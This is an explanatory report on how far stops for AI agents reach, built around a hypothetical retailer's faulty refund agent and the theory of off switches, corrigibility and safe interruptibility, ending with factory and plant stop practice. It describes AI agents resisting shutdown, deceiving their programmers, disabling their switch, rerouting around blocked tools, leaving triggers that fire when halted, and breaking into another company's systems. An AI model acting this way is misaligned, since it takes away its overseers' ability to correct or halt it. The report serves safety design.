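# Narrow and broad stops for AI systems: halting harm without halting the business

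## What can be stopped in an AI system, and how widely

An AI agent is an AI model joined to a program that lets it act on other systems over several steps. It might read a shopper's complaint, look up the order, work out that the shop owes money and pay it, with nobody checking in between. The developer is the company that makes the model and usually hosts it, and the deployer is the business that uses the agent. When an agent does damage, the deployer has to stop it. The deployer can do so narrowly, by halting one request, tool, agent or kind of use while the rest keeps running, or broadly, by halting a whole service, model or fleet of agents.

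In 2026, developers, legislators and businesses all had reason to ask how much harm a narrow stop misses and how much ordinary business a broad one halts. The legal scholar Perez (2026) recounts two incidents in *The Law of Stop*. In June, the developer Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone because a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them and the company could not sort its users by nationality. A few weeks later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the means of halting them. But Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*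 that work businesses have built around a model could fail overnight if the model disappeared. Few firms had a narrower stop ready. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time.

Suppose a retailer runs 20 agents, all on one model that a developer hosts. One agent handles refunds. It shares a payment service, the software that moves the retailer's money, with three others, which charge for orders, bill subscriptions and pay suppliers. The other 16 do work such as answering questions, writing product descriptions and watching the stock, and never touch money. The refund agent starts approving refunds for goods that nobody has sent back. By the time someone notices, some of the money has gone, more payment instructions are waiting in the payment service's queue, and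 the agent is halfway through another batch of cases. The retailer wants to stop the bad refunds and keep selling.

### The parts of an agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as a model with tools, outside data sources, memory and planning routines, plus the privileges it needs to act. For anyone who has to stop an agent, the important distinction is between the model and everything else.

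The model takes in text and produces text. Given a complaint and an order history, the refund agent's model might produce a line for a £60 refund on a pair of boots. No money moves until the agent program, ordinary software that acts on the model's output, passes that line to the payment service. The program does this through a tool, which is a connection to another system, such as the payment service, the order database or the email account. It also needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets it use the account. Memory holds notes for the agent's next run. All of this needs servers, usually run by different firms. The program runs on machines that the retailer owns or rents from a cloud company, while the model runs on its developer's machines.

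Perez infers from this split that a model's written objections to a shutdown have no effect unless the program executes them. Because the program is conventional software, revoking its credential, closing its account or cutting its connection will stop it whatever the model writes. These measures work only while the agent cannot get at the controls itself, which Perez makes a condition of any reliable stop. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that this condition is hard to meet.

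### Six places to apply a halt

A site of interruption is a place in the system where someone can apply a halt. Perez describes six and finds a gap in each of the six, while acknowledging that there are other sites.

The developer controls two of these stops. It can stop the model from generating anything new, or stop the servers the model runs on from answering requests. Either way, the refund agent gets no further decisions from the model, but the agent's program keeps running and may carry out instructions the model issued a minute earlier. A deployer would probably struggle to tell which stop the developer had used.

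The retailer itself controls the interfaces, the points where the program acts on tools and services, so it can cut the refund agent off from the payment service without asking anyone. But according to Perez, the program may retry, use another tool or send the task by a different route. An agent that can no longer pay a refund might issue store credit, or email the accounts department and get a person to pay it.

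The retailer or its cloud company can also shut down the server on which the program runs. This has the advantage of leaving the developer's model available to everybody else who uses it, but the program can start again on another machine. Vendors seem to have that in mind. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes a kill switch, launched by the security company CrowdStrike, that combines several stops. It terminates an agent where it runs, blocks it from launching again and cuts its access to the company network.

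Below the model's servers, the next places to stop an AI system are the processors and the power supply. Chip makers and regulators control access to processors, but export controls govern only who may acquire a chip, not how it operates afterwards. Perez cites proposals for chips that would need a periodically renewed licence key to keep working. A utility or a data centre can cut the electricity, but this may corrupt the logs that investigators need. Neither site is much use to a shop with a refund problem, because a stop there would halt far more than refunds and the shop controls neither. Perez adds one more site that came to light in the July break-in, the channel agents use to pass messages to each other. In that case, it was a shared store of software components that the agents were only supposed to read.

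Halting any one site does not stop the whole system, and Perez's list does not set the order in which to shut the sites down. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports consistent advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's interim guidance of August 2026 tells organisations to make sure they can halt agents immediately, where necessary by restricting both network access and communication with the model's infrastructure.

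Even stopping an agent at all the sites together does not undo the effects it has already produced outside its own running environment, such as messages sent, orders placed and records changed. Perez calls these effects the blind spot. For the retailer, stopping the agent does not bring back the money that reached strangers' accounts before anyone noticed.

### From one request to the whole service

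The site of a halt is where it is applied, and its scope is how much it stops. Halts at the same site can differ in scope. At the model, for example, a developer can refuse a single request or switch the model off for everyone. The table below lists scopes from smallest to largest. A session is one run of an agent, which here means one shopper's case from beginning to end. A customer is a business with an account with the developer, which here means the retailer.

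| Scope of the stop | What halts | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| One request | One refund decision | The rest of that case, and the next wrong refund |
| One session | One shopper's case, with all the steps left in it | Every other case, with the same fault |
| One tool | The refund agent's access to the payment service | The agent's other work, including emails that promise refunds |
| One agent | All the refund agent's work, correct refunds included | The other 19 agents |
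| One customer | The model's answers to all 20 of the retailer's agents | The developer's other customers |
| One kind of use | Refund decisions at every business on the developer's service | All other uses, at the retailer and elsewhere |
| One model | All 20 agents, and everyone else who uses that model | The developer's other models |
| The whole service | Everything the developer hosts | Copies of models that other firms run |

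None of the stops in the table, including the last, halts refunds already in the payment service's queue unless someone also acts on that service, which can pay them out without the AI. Using its own hypothetical payment, an opinion piece in Gulf News also argues that halting the agent may not cancel an instruction it has sent, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. A wider stop is therefore not automatically more thorough, and one clerk with access to the queue could do more about this morning's refunds than switching off the developer's entire service.

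Ending an agent's session is a narrower stop than removing the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) separates revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from deprovisioning, which permanently removes its identity and everything that identity entitles it to. An agent that has lost only its session may keep its registration and the trust that other systems place in it, so the retailer's agent could return for the next shopper. Agents can also create sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) repeats a warning from the legal literature that stopping the parent may mean acting on each sub-agent too. It proposes making credentials hereditary, so that revoking one also invalidates every credential derived from it.

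Whether the retailer can stop one agent from using one tool depends on whether that agent has its own credential. If the refund agent has its own credential for the payment service, the retailer can revoke it without affecting the other three agents. If all four share a credential, revoking it also stops the retailer from charging for orders, billing subscriptions and paying suppliers. Sharing keys between agents is also a security risk, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns against it because attackers can steal the keys and pass for a trusted agent. The British guidance recommends a distinct identity for each agent, and a security researcher whom IT Brew interviewed would add credentials that expire automatically, so that an agent nobody has managed to stop eventually loses access.

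Vendors now sell the one-agent stop as a product. In July 2026, JetStream Security announced a switch that it says shuts down a single agent without affecting other AI operations, because each agent's authority comes from its own entitlements (Help Net Security, *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*, 2026). The vendor's own description shows that customers want the narrow stop, but it is not evidence of how the switch behaves when four agents share a login.

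The developer mostly controls stops at the level of the customer account and above. The retailer can stop sending requests to the model, but it cannot stop the model for anyone else, and it may have little say if the developer decides to. A stop by kind of use is unusual in this list because it leaves nearly all of the retailer's work running but, if the developer applies it, also affects every other shop on the service, including those whose refunds were fine. (A retailer could apply its own version by refusing refund approvals from any of its agents.) This stop also needs a filter that can recognise the use. Perez describes one in a model that Anthropic released with classifiers, programs that sort requests by subject, which diverted questions that touched on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Refund decisions would probably be harder to pick out, since a wrong approval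 looks much like a right one.

The stops at the top of the table are clearly disruptive. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* argues that a large organisation runs thousands of connected models, agents and outside services, and that shutting them all down to stop one would do more damage than the incident. The article was written by an executive at a software vendor, ThoughtSpot, and gives no figures, but the retailer's case supports it on a small scale, since nineteen agents sat idle because of one.

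### What a stop has to achieve

A stop has to act on the right target, halt all of the harmful activity, and leave the system in a safe state. It can do any one of these without the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

A well-targeted stop halts the harmful activity and leaves the rest running. Stopping harmless activity is a false stop. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". For example, the retailer's first sign of trouble is money leaving through a service that four agents use. If the agents share a credential, the payment records may not show which agent requested which payment, and someone in a hurry could well suspend the wrong one.

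Halting all of the harmful activity is difficult because an agent can leave work running after it is stopped. According to Lu (2026) in *Safe AI Evaluation*, the agent may have delegated a task to another agent, scheduled an action for later, or launched a program that runs independently. A program could even be set to start when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent, so that stopping the agent triggers it. Lu is writing about the environments in which laboratories test agents, but all of these things can happen elsewhere.

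*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the usual signs of a successful stop don't prove that all the work has stopped. An acknowledged cancellation shows that some endpoint accepted or attempted the request, but the underlying work may continue. A process exit shows only that one process has ended. A revoked token no longer grants access, but credentials derived from it may, and a payment service may never check the token again for a job it has already accepted.

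Zhu and Wang's central example is close to the retailer's problem. A remote worker acts on the authority of two separate sources, A and B. Work under A has put a message in a queue and reserved a resource. Even after the operator cancels the task, revokes A's token and sees the local process exit, the worker can still pick up the message and complete the action. Deleting the worker would prevent that but would also stop B's valid work, while leaving it running would let it keep acting on A's authority. In the retailer's case, A is the refund agent, B is the order agent and the worker is the payment service, so the first two tests conflict. Zhu and Wang propose a barrier at the point where an action takes effect. It refuses anything that still depends on A, and the worker may continue only on authority that B can supply alone. Where the evidence is incomplete, they would have the system report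 the result as indeterminate and not count it as a stop. All of this requires knowing which source each piece of work came from. Lu warns that incomplete records make it harder to stop only the affected work, and that a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks.

The last test is whether the stop leaves the system in a safe state. The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state" but, as Perez observes, never defines the phrase. A workable definition is a condition in which the halted system causes no further harm, including harm from the halt itself, which people often forget. Suppose the retailer stops the refund agent after it has marked a parcel as returned but before it has paid the refund. The shopper now has neither the boots nor the £60, and the records may not show that a refund is still owed. Other shoppers with valid claims are also left waiting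 because the agent is no longer running.

So a safe state often requires a fallback, which can be a person, a simpler program or another model that takes over the work. Where a service must keep operating, Lu would have a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. But if the agent is doing harm, the harm continues until then. The retailer can reasonably stop its agent before finding staff to take over, because refunds can usually wait an afternoon. That would not be reasonable for a deployer whose agent does something people depend on minute by minute.

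A good stop for the retailer would revoke the refund agent's credential for the payment service, hold the instructions it has already queued, suspend the agent and any work it has handed on, and give the open cases to staff. Every step depends on the agent having its own credential and the queue recording who sent each instruction. If the login is shared and the queue is unlabelled, the narrowest stop that halts every waiting refund also stops the retailer from taking payments.

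## What theory says about narrow and broad stops

The retailer whose agent pays out bad refunds can suspend that one agent, which costs little but does nothing if the fault lies elsewhere. It can instead suspend all 20, which costs a lot but is sure to include the faulty one. The retailer can mostly calculate how confident it needs to be before it tries suspending only the one. The formal literature on shutdown has concentrated instead on whether an agent would let anyone stop it at all. Its models nearly always have a single button, and their assumptions about what happens after someone presses it matter a good deal for narrow stops.

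### When the narrow stop is worth trying

The following comparison uses invented figures and does not come from the literature. Let q be the probability that the narrow stop hits the right target. Let N and B be the hourly costs of the narrow and broad stops in lost business, and let D be how many hours either stop lasts. If the narrow stop misses, harm continues at H dollars an hour until someone notices after T hours and the company applies the broad stop.

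Going straight to the broad stop costs BD. Trying the narrow stop first costs ND if it hits and HT + BD if it misses (ignoring the small cost of having stopped the wrong agent for a while). On average, trying the narrow stop first is cheaper when

q/(1 − q) > HT/((B − N)D)

The left side is the odds that the narrow stop works. The right side is the harm that continues if it fails, divided by the money saved if it works.

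Suppose an American company in the retailer's position loses $20,000 an hour with everything off and $1,000 an hour with only the refund agent off. The repair takes four hours, and a miss would take an hour to notice. A hit then saves $76,000. If the fault does $40,000 of harm an hour, the company should try the narrow stop whenever q is above 34%, even if it thinks it has probably picked the wrong agent. If the harm is $500,000 an hour, q has to be above 87%.

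The time it takes to notice that a narrow stop has missed matters as much as the rate of harm, because the formula multiplies the two. If the harm stays at $500,000 an hour but a monitor shows the company within six minutes whether the losses have stopped, the threshold falls from 87% to 40%. Checking whether a narrow stop has worked may therefore be a better investment than getting better at choosing the target.

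The formula also assumes that a broad stop has to last as long as the repair, which often isn't true. The company could switch everything off for half an hour, find the faulty agent, and restart the other 19 while it repairs that one. That would cost $13,500, compared with $80,000 for four hours with everything off. With harm at $40,000 an hour, it is also cheaper than trying the narrow stop first, unless the company is at least 92% sure which agent is faulty. This works only if half an hour is enough to find the fault and the agents restart cleanly.

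Irreversible harm is a more serious problem for the formula, which assumes that harm builds up steadily and that money can make up for it. If an agent is emailing customers' medical records to strangers, the first few minutes may do most of the damage, and no later payment gets the records back. The company could enter a very large cost for a miss, but at $50 million the threshold is 99.8%, which in practice means always using the broad stop. A company that a single miss could bankrupt also shouldn't rely on averages.

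A fault that all the agents share changes the meaning of q. The retailer's agents all run on one model, so the company may correctly identify the agent that paid the bad refunds and still leave the same fault in the others. If it is 90% sure of the agent but thinks there is an even chance that the cause lies in the model, q is only 45%. That is high enough at $40,000 an hour but far too low at $500,000.

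The broad stop can also cause damage beyond lost business. Perez points out that even the stop button on an escalator can injure riders if someone presses it without cause. If the broad stop does one-off damage S, the saving from a hit becomes (B − N)D + S. With S at $400,000, the threshold at $500,000 an hour drops from 87% to 51%. This adjustment depends on a good estimate of S. The formula isn't much help if either mistake could kill someone.

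### Why an agent might leave its switch alone

So far we have assumed that the agent stops when someone stops it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when an agent that could disable its own off switch would choose not to. Their agent is considering an action worth U to a human overseer. It can act at once and bypass the overseer, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or announce the action and wait for the overseer to allow the action or switch the agent off. The agent's only goal is to do what is best for the overseer, but it doesn't know U.

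Suppose the refund agent has a batch of claims that has a 70% chance of being genuine and a 30% chance of being bogus. Paying genuine claims is worth $300 to the shop in customers kept, while paying bogus ones costs it $500. Paying at once is therefore worth 0.7 × $300 − 0.3 × $500 = $60 on average. Waiting for an overseer who always judges correctly is worth 0.7 × $300 = $210, because the overseer blocks the batch if it is bogus. The agent thus gains $150 by leaving its switch alone, which equals the loss it expects the overseer to prevent. It needs no separate instruction to obey, because it learns something from the overseer's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational overseer is never the worse choice, and that it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

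The result depends heavily on how well the overseer judges. If the overseer judges a batch correctly with probability r, waiting is worth 210r − 150(1 − r) dollars, which is better than acting at once only when r is above 58%. Below that, an agent acting in the shop's interests would do better to disable the switch. An agent that is certain the claims are genuine has nothing to learn from the overseer, so any chance of a mistaken veto is a reason not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

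When the agent's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they can state the trade-off exactly. The gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the overseer lets the action go ahead, π′ is how fast that probability rises as U rises, E[ ] denotes an average, and Pr(C) is the probability that the overseer overrules the agent's best guess. A more uncertain agent gains more from waiting, provided that the overseer's choices track what is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption that the agent's beliefs follow a bell curve and works out the agent's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. That choice depends on only five statistics.

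Both too much and too little uncertainty cause problems for an agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies produces less value, and that the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports 1,000 simulations in which an agent learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices. Agents that kept only a single best estimate of those preferences, with no uncertainty around it, never deferred to the person.

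The game covers one action and one switch, and it sets the value of being off at zero. This works for an action that hasn't begun, because U then measures how much better or worse acting is than not acting. It is less suitable for an agent halfway through a batch, when the harm done by stopping depends on the timing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the overseer is the agent's only source of information in their game. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

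### Two tasks and two buttons

The game extends easily to two tasks, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't do this. If the tasks are worth a and b, an overseer with a single button keeps both or loses both, so the best available result is max(a + b, 0), the larger of a + b and zero. With a button for each task, the best result is max(a, 0) + max(b, 0). This is never smaller than the single-button result, because it is at least a + b and at least zero.

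If answering customers' questions is worth $300 and the refunds lose $500, a single button that stops both tasks gets the shop to zero, while separate buttons let it stop only the refunds and keep the $300. If the refunds lose only $100, the two tasks together are worth $200, so a sensible overseer with one button leaves both running and the bad refunds continue. A shop with only a broad stop therefore loses good work when someone presses the button, and it tolerates harm when the rest of the work is too valuable to switch off.

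If each task has the same odds as the batch of refunds, independently of the other, one button is worth $294 on average and two are worth $420. Both figures assume that the overseer judges correctly and that stopping one task doesn't change the value of the other.

Judging each task separately can be much harder than judging the total. The retailer would have this problem if its four payment agents shared a login. Suppose an overseer judges the two tasks together without error, but is right about each task alone only with probability r. Two buttons are then worth 720r − 300 dollars, which exceeds the broad stop's $294 only if r is above 82.5%. An overseer who is right about individual tasks 80% of the time would do slightly better with the broad stop.

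An overseer may seem to make mistakes because her values conflict, not because she is careless. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person with two conflicting values, such as saving money and keeping customers. When neither option is better on both counts, she may choose differently on different days. To the agent this looks like error, and an agent that is certain of her preferences will then always evade her supervision. They recommend letting people answer that two options aren't comparable. They also show that if consulting the overseer has a downside, an agent with no uncertainty avoids supervision even when she is perfectly rational. This is a concern for any plan to have 20 agents ask for 20 separate approvals, since someone will be tempted to train the agents to ask less often.

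A further objection, which Benavoli and colleagues attribute to Garber and colleagues, is that the agent and the overseer may want the same thing but believe different things about the world. Benavoli and colleagues accept that this undermines the guarantees in both the original game and their own version, and they leave a fix to future work.

Tasks that depend on each other cause a different kind of mistake. Suppose a second agent inspects photographs of returned goods and passes its reports to the refund agent. The refund agent is worth $300, while the inspection agent loses $100 because it keeps mislabelling stock. An overseer who judges each agent separately stops the inspection agent. Without the reports, the refund agent approves every claim and loses $500. With a single button that stops both agents, the overseer would have left them running and gained $200.

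The overseer could still have left both agents on, so the extra button alone didn't cause the problem. An overseer who compares every combination of running and stopped agents never does worse by having more buttons. But the number of combinations grows from four with two agents to more than a million with 20. Once tasks interact, nobody can check them all, so a narrow stop works only as well as the overseer understands what depends on what.

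### Designing an agent that doesn't resist

In the off-switch game, the agent cooperates because it is uncertain, and stops cooperating when it becomes confident. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) wanted a more reliable basis for cooperation. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with outside correction. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive them, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and makes sure that any agents it creates are corrigible too.

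"Corrigibility" considers an agent with a shutdown button and looks for a utility function, the score that the agent tries to maximise, that meets five requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It shouldn't try to prevent or cause the press. It should create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Until someone presses the button, it should do its normal work.

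Designers can give an agent points for shutting down when told to, but the right number is hard to choose. Suppose an agent expects 100 points from its normal work, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. If shutting down earns it 20 points, its average is 60. The agent could put some of its effort into misleading its programmers, which would lower the points from its normal work to 90 but cut the chance of a press to 10%, raising its average to 83. If shutting down earns 200 points, the agent has a reason to get itself shut down instead. Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately do harm so that someone presses the button.

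They then examine a technique called utility indifference, which they credit to Stuart Armstrong. When someone presses the button, the agent receives a compensation of

f = E[normal score if nobody presses] − E[shutdown score if someone presses]

so that it expects the same total either way. In the example, the agent with 20 points for shutting down would receive another 80. It no longer gains anything by paying to change the chance of a press, and it still shuts down when the press comes.

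Even so, the technique fails three of the five requirements, and Soares and colleagues think it meets a fourth, getting on with normal work, only in an undesirable way. The compensation covers whatever the agent loses in the shutdown case, so the agent has no reason to prepare for that case. In their example, an agent writing the control software for heavy machinery on a building site wouldn't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery respond to a stop command. The agent also has an incentive to arrange for the button to be pressed when an outcome is bad. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin gives it an expected score of 5. Building a small arm that presses the button on tails raises this to 10, because the agent is compensated according to what it would expect if the button stayed unpressed, and with the arm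 in place that happens only when the coin lands heads. For the same reason, the agent would remove an arm that pressed the button on heads, and so prevent a press.

Another worry about narrow stops is how much fine-tuning they would need. Soares and colleagues mention that an agent taking many steps would need a separate compensation term for every partial history of actions and observations. Having twenty buttons would presumably multiply those terms, and the right compensation for stopping refunds might depend on whether the inspection agent was still running.

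Two theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025), which Benavoli and colleagues summarise, suggest that these failures have a deeper cause than the choice of formula. An agent that has a preference about whether its button is pressed will try to prevent or cause the press accordingly, and an agent that discriminates between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Thornley also observes that an agent may give something up now so that it can manipulate the button later. The theorems concern a single button and depend on the agent's preferences, so they don't require the halted state to be safe for anyone.

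An agent should have less to gain by resisting a narrow stop, because it loses only part of its work. But a narrow stop also leaves the agent running with its remaining access, which gives it more ways to get around the stop. Thornley's results don't settle which effect is larger.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) disputes how much the theorems prove about realistic agents. It argues that they describe an agent's unconditional preferences about the button, while the preferences that matter are conditional on whether a human has asked for shutdown. A request is credible evidence that something is wrong. Because a catastrophe would be so bad, many agents that care about the outcome would want to shut down after receiving one, and an agent that cares about human wishes wouldn't be indifferent between obeying an order and trying to avoid it. Someone could reply that a dangerous agent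 may be badly confused about what people want, or not care, and this seems to be the real disagreement. The argument is somewhat reassuring about an agent with decent values and a faulty plan, but less so about an agent with faulty values. Benavoli and colleagues note that several current models have sometimes worked around a shutdown command in tests to finish a task, so the case of an agent with faulty values needs an answer too.

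Their own proposal ranks the stop command above everything else. They describe each of the agent's options in two parts, whether it shuts down and what it does about its tasks. The agent has to prefer stopping when told to stop and continuing otherwise. They doubt that an agent would reliably learn this from examples. If the training examples don't record whether the person had asked for a stop, the agent learns to favour whichever outcome was more common.

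A bonus for obeying a stop instruction works only if the designer knows how much work the agent will have. With a bonus of 1,000 points and tasks worth 300 each, the agent will give up three tasks to obey, but not four. A larger bonus only raises the limit. An infinite bonus removes the limit but makes the agent useless, because infinity plus 300 equals infinity plus 100, so the agent can no longer tell good work from poor work.

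Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose a lexicographic ranking, in which the agent compares options first by whether they follow the stop instruction and considers the tasks only to break a tie. No number of tasks can then outweigh the instruction, and the agent can still choose between tasks when nobody has told it to stop. They leave building such a ranking into a real system for future work.

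This is a broad stop, since one yes-or-no variable covers every task. The natural extension would be to give each task its own variable, ranked above that task. But Benavoli and colleagues assume that preferences about stopping are independent of preferences about the work. That is reasonable for an emergency stop but false for the two agents that handle returns. A designer would also have to decide what happens when two top-ranked instructions conflict, such as an order to stop all payments from the refund system and an order to keep paying suppliers through it.

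### Stops that change what an agent learns

An agent that is still learning raises another problem, because it also learns from interruptions. Suppose an accountant takes over the refund agent's cases every Friday afternoon, and the agent is rewarded for closing cases. It might learn to push refunds through on Friday morning. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) defined a safely interruptible agent as one that neither seeks nor avoids such interruptions.

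*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains that this depends on the learning method. In Q-learning, the agent estimates an action's value by assuming that it will take the best available action next, even if it doesn't. An override by the accountant therefore doesn't lower the estimate. In Sarsa, another method, the agent uses the action that actually came next, even if the accountant forced it, so an interruption lowers the estimated value of whatever led up to it. Policy-gradient methods, which developers also use to train language models, have the same problem, although a simple modification can sometimes fix it. The result for Q-learning applies to interruptions that replace the agent's action, not to ones that freeze the agent in place.

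The formal definition of safe interruptibility is useful for narrow stops. As *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates it, an interruption hands control to a separate interruption policy with some probability. That probability must leave the agent enough freedom to learn, and it approaches one over time so that the agent eventually always responds. The agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns the behaviour that would be best in a world without interruptions.

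This result doesn't require the interruption policy to halt everything. The policy could block refund approvals and let the agent keep answering questions. Of the formal results on shutdown, this one probably fits partial stops best, but it covers what the agent learns, not what the stop accomplishes. The interruption policy determines the halted state, and someone else has to make sure that state is safe.

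The result also weakens when several agents learn side by side. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows that conditions sufficient for agents that learn about the whole group's joint actions are not sufficient for agents that learn independently. An independent learner sees the consequences of another agent's interruption without knowing the cause. If the retailer kept suspending the inspection agent, a refund agent that was still learning could adapt to the gaps, even though nobody had interrupted it.

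### What a stop leaves behind

Most of this work assumes that a safe halted state exists. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers already have a score that rewards safe shutdown, and they call this assumption unrealistic. An agent on one computer with little contact with the outside world could save its state and turn off the power. An agent that has begun constructing a building is harder to shut down safely. If it immediately stops controlling the heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to dismantle the unfinished building, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days, so the shutdown is only partial at first.

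Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make the halted state part of the definition. They require three things of an agent. Obedience means that it shuts down whenever the human requests it, along with any agents it has created. Vigilance means that the human requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, so the agent mustn't hide or distort what the human needs to know. Caution means that shutting the agent down does no harm on average:

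E[U if the agent shuts down] ≥ 0

where zero is a neutral outcome for the human.

The last requirement is needed because an agent could obey every command and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose an agent that runs an electricity network does 50 points of harm, but switching it off would cause blackouts that do 1,000. A sensible overseer would leave it on, so it would never receive a shutdown command to obey. This can't happen in the off-switch game, where being off is worth zero by definition. Carey and Everitt treat that zero as something a designer has to achieve.

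With all three in place, the agent provably leaves the human no worse off than neutral. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks the agent to stop and it does. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which caution guarantees is at least neutral.

These requirements are hard to meet. Vigilance requires constant supervision. Vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt concede that a designer who had that could simply tell the agent to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as training agents to prefer actions with small or reversible effects, which doesn't require full knowledge of what the human values. They also analyse Jessica Taylor's variant of utility indifference, in which the agent plans both for being told to stop and for being told to continue, while ignoring its own influence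 over which happens. This gives the agent a reason to keep the building site's machinery stoppable, but not to inform the human properly. Caution also holds only on average, so an agent could satisfy it and still do serious damage if someone halted it at the wrong moment.

Benavoli and colleagues rely on the agent's surroundings to cope with a sudden stop. Their stop command outranks every other goal, so the agent can't delay to tidy up. Similarly, when an aircraft's autopilot shuts down, a qualified pilot takes over, or a system enters a fail-safe state if no pilot is available. This looks like the better arrangement when the agent itself is the problem, since an agent that has just approved hundreds of bad refunds is a poor choice to sort out the open cases. However, someone has to arrange in advance for a person or system to take over.

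Carey and Everitt consider only one instruction, to shut down completely, and argue that solving this case is probably key to the general problem of correcting an agent. One of their reasons is that a system is unlikely to resist further correction once it has shut down. This reason doesn't apply to a narrow stop, because the rest of the system is still running and may be able to restart the halted part.

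A narrow stop isn't necessarily safe just because a full shutdown is. If the retailer turns off all 20 agents, it loses sales but takes no orders that it can't fulfil, but if it turns off only the stock agent, the other 19 keep selling goods that may not be in the warehouse. Even after a successful test of the full shutdown, the retailer would have to examine the state that each narrow stop leaves behind to show that those stops were safe.

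## How factories, railways, markets and software services stop

Engineers in older industries have had to decide what condition a stopped machine should be in, because a machine that stops badly can hurt someone. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt but keeps the power on.

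If a robot arm needs power to grip a sheet of glass, a category 0 stop cuts the power, so the arm drops the glass. A category 1 stop gives the arm a few seconds to put the glass down before cutting power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on so the arm can hold the glass in mid-air, ready to carry on. Both gentler stops rely on the machine's own controls, category 1 for a few more seconds and category 2 for as long as the stop lasts. If the controls are faulty, a category 0 stop may be the only one that works.

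The retailer has similar options for its refund agent. It can kill the agent's program immediately, let the agent finish its current case before revoking its credential, or pause the agent without revoking its credential. If the agent is allowed to finish its case, it might pay another bad refund.

A separate standard, ISO 13850, covers emergency stops. Perez reports that it requires a single human action to start the stop, and that the stop must override every other function. A bystander can therefore press the button without working out which part has failed. But an immediate stop is hard on escalator riders, so Washington's Metro kept it for emergencies and used a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which slowed the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres).

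The Metro also kept quiet about its emergency buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing had caught in it. In February 2026, riders at a Boston-area station passed a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The two incidents suggest that a company worried about false stops shouldn't hide the control, though they can't prove that the campaign worked.

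### When stopping causes the accident

Unlike an escalator, a chemical plant can't safely stop at once. Perez explains that the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check, and that an abrupt halt may let them escape. If a reaction gives off heat, for instance, cutting the power could stop the cooling pumps but not the reaction, causing the release that the halt was meant to prevent.

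Engineers set the order of a plant's shutdown in advance and build several layers of protection around it. An operator responds to an alarm first. If a reading crosses a fixed threshold, an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves takes the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment deal with anything the automatic system fails to stop. Plants are also commonly designed so that a loss of power or a control signal moves the process towards the safe state.

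The design also has to settle who may order a stop. US federal law assigns emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators". California went further for its refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant. Any refinery employee there may recommend a partial or complete shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. An employee who notices a danger can therefore start the process without knowing how to shut the unit down.

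Being able to stop a process doesn't help if nobody understands the alarm. In 2014, alarms at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, showed high pressure in the equipment. The operators blamed a familiar condensation problem, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. Its release killed four workers.

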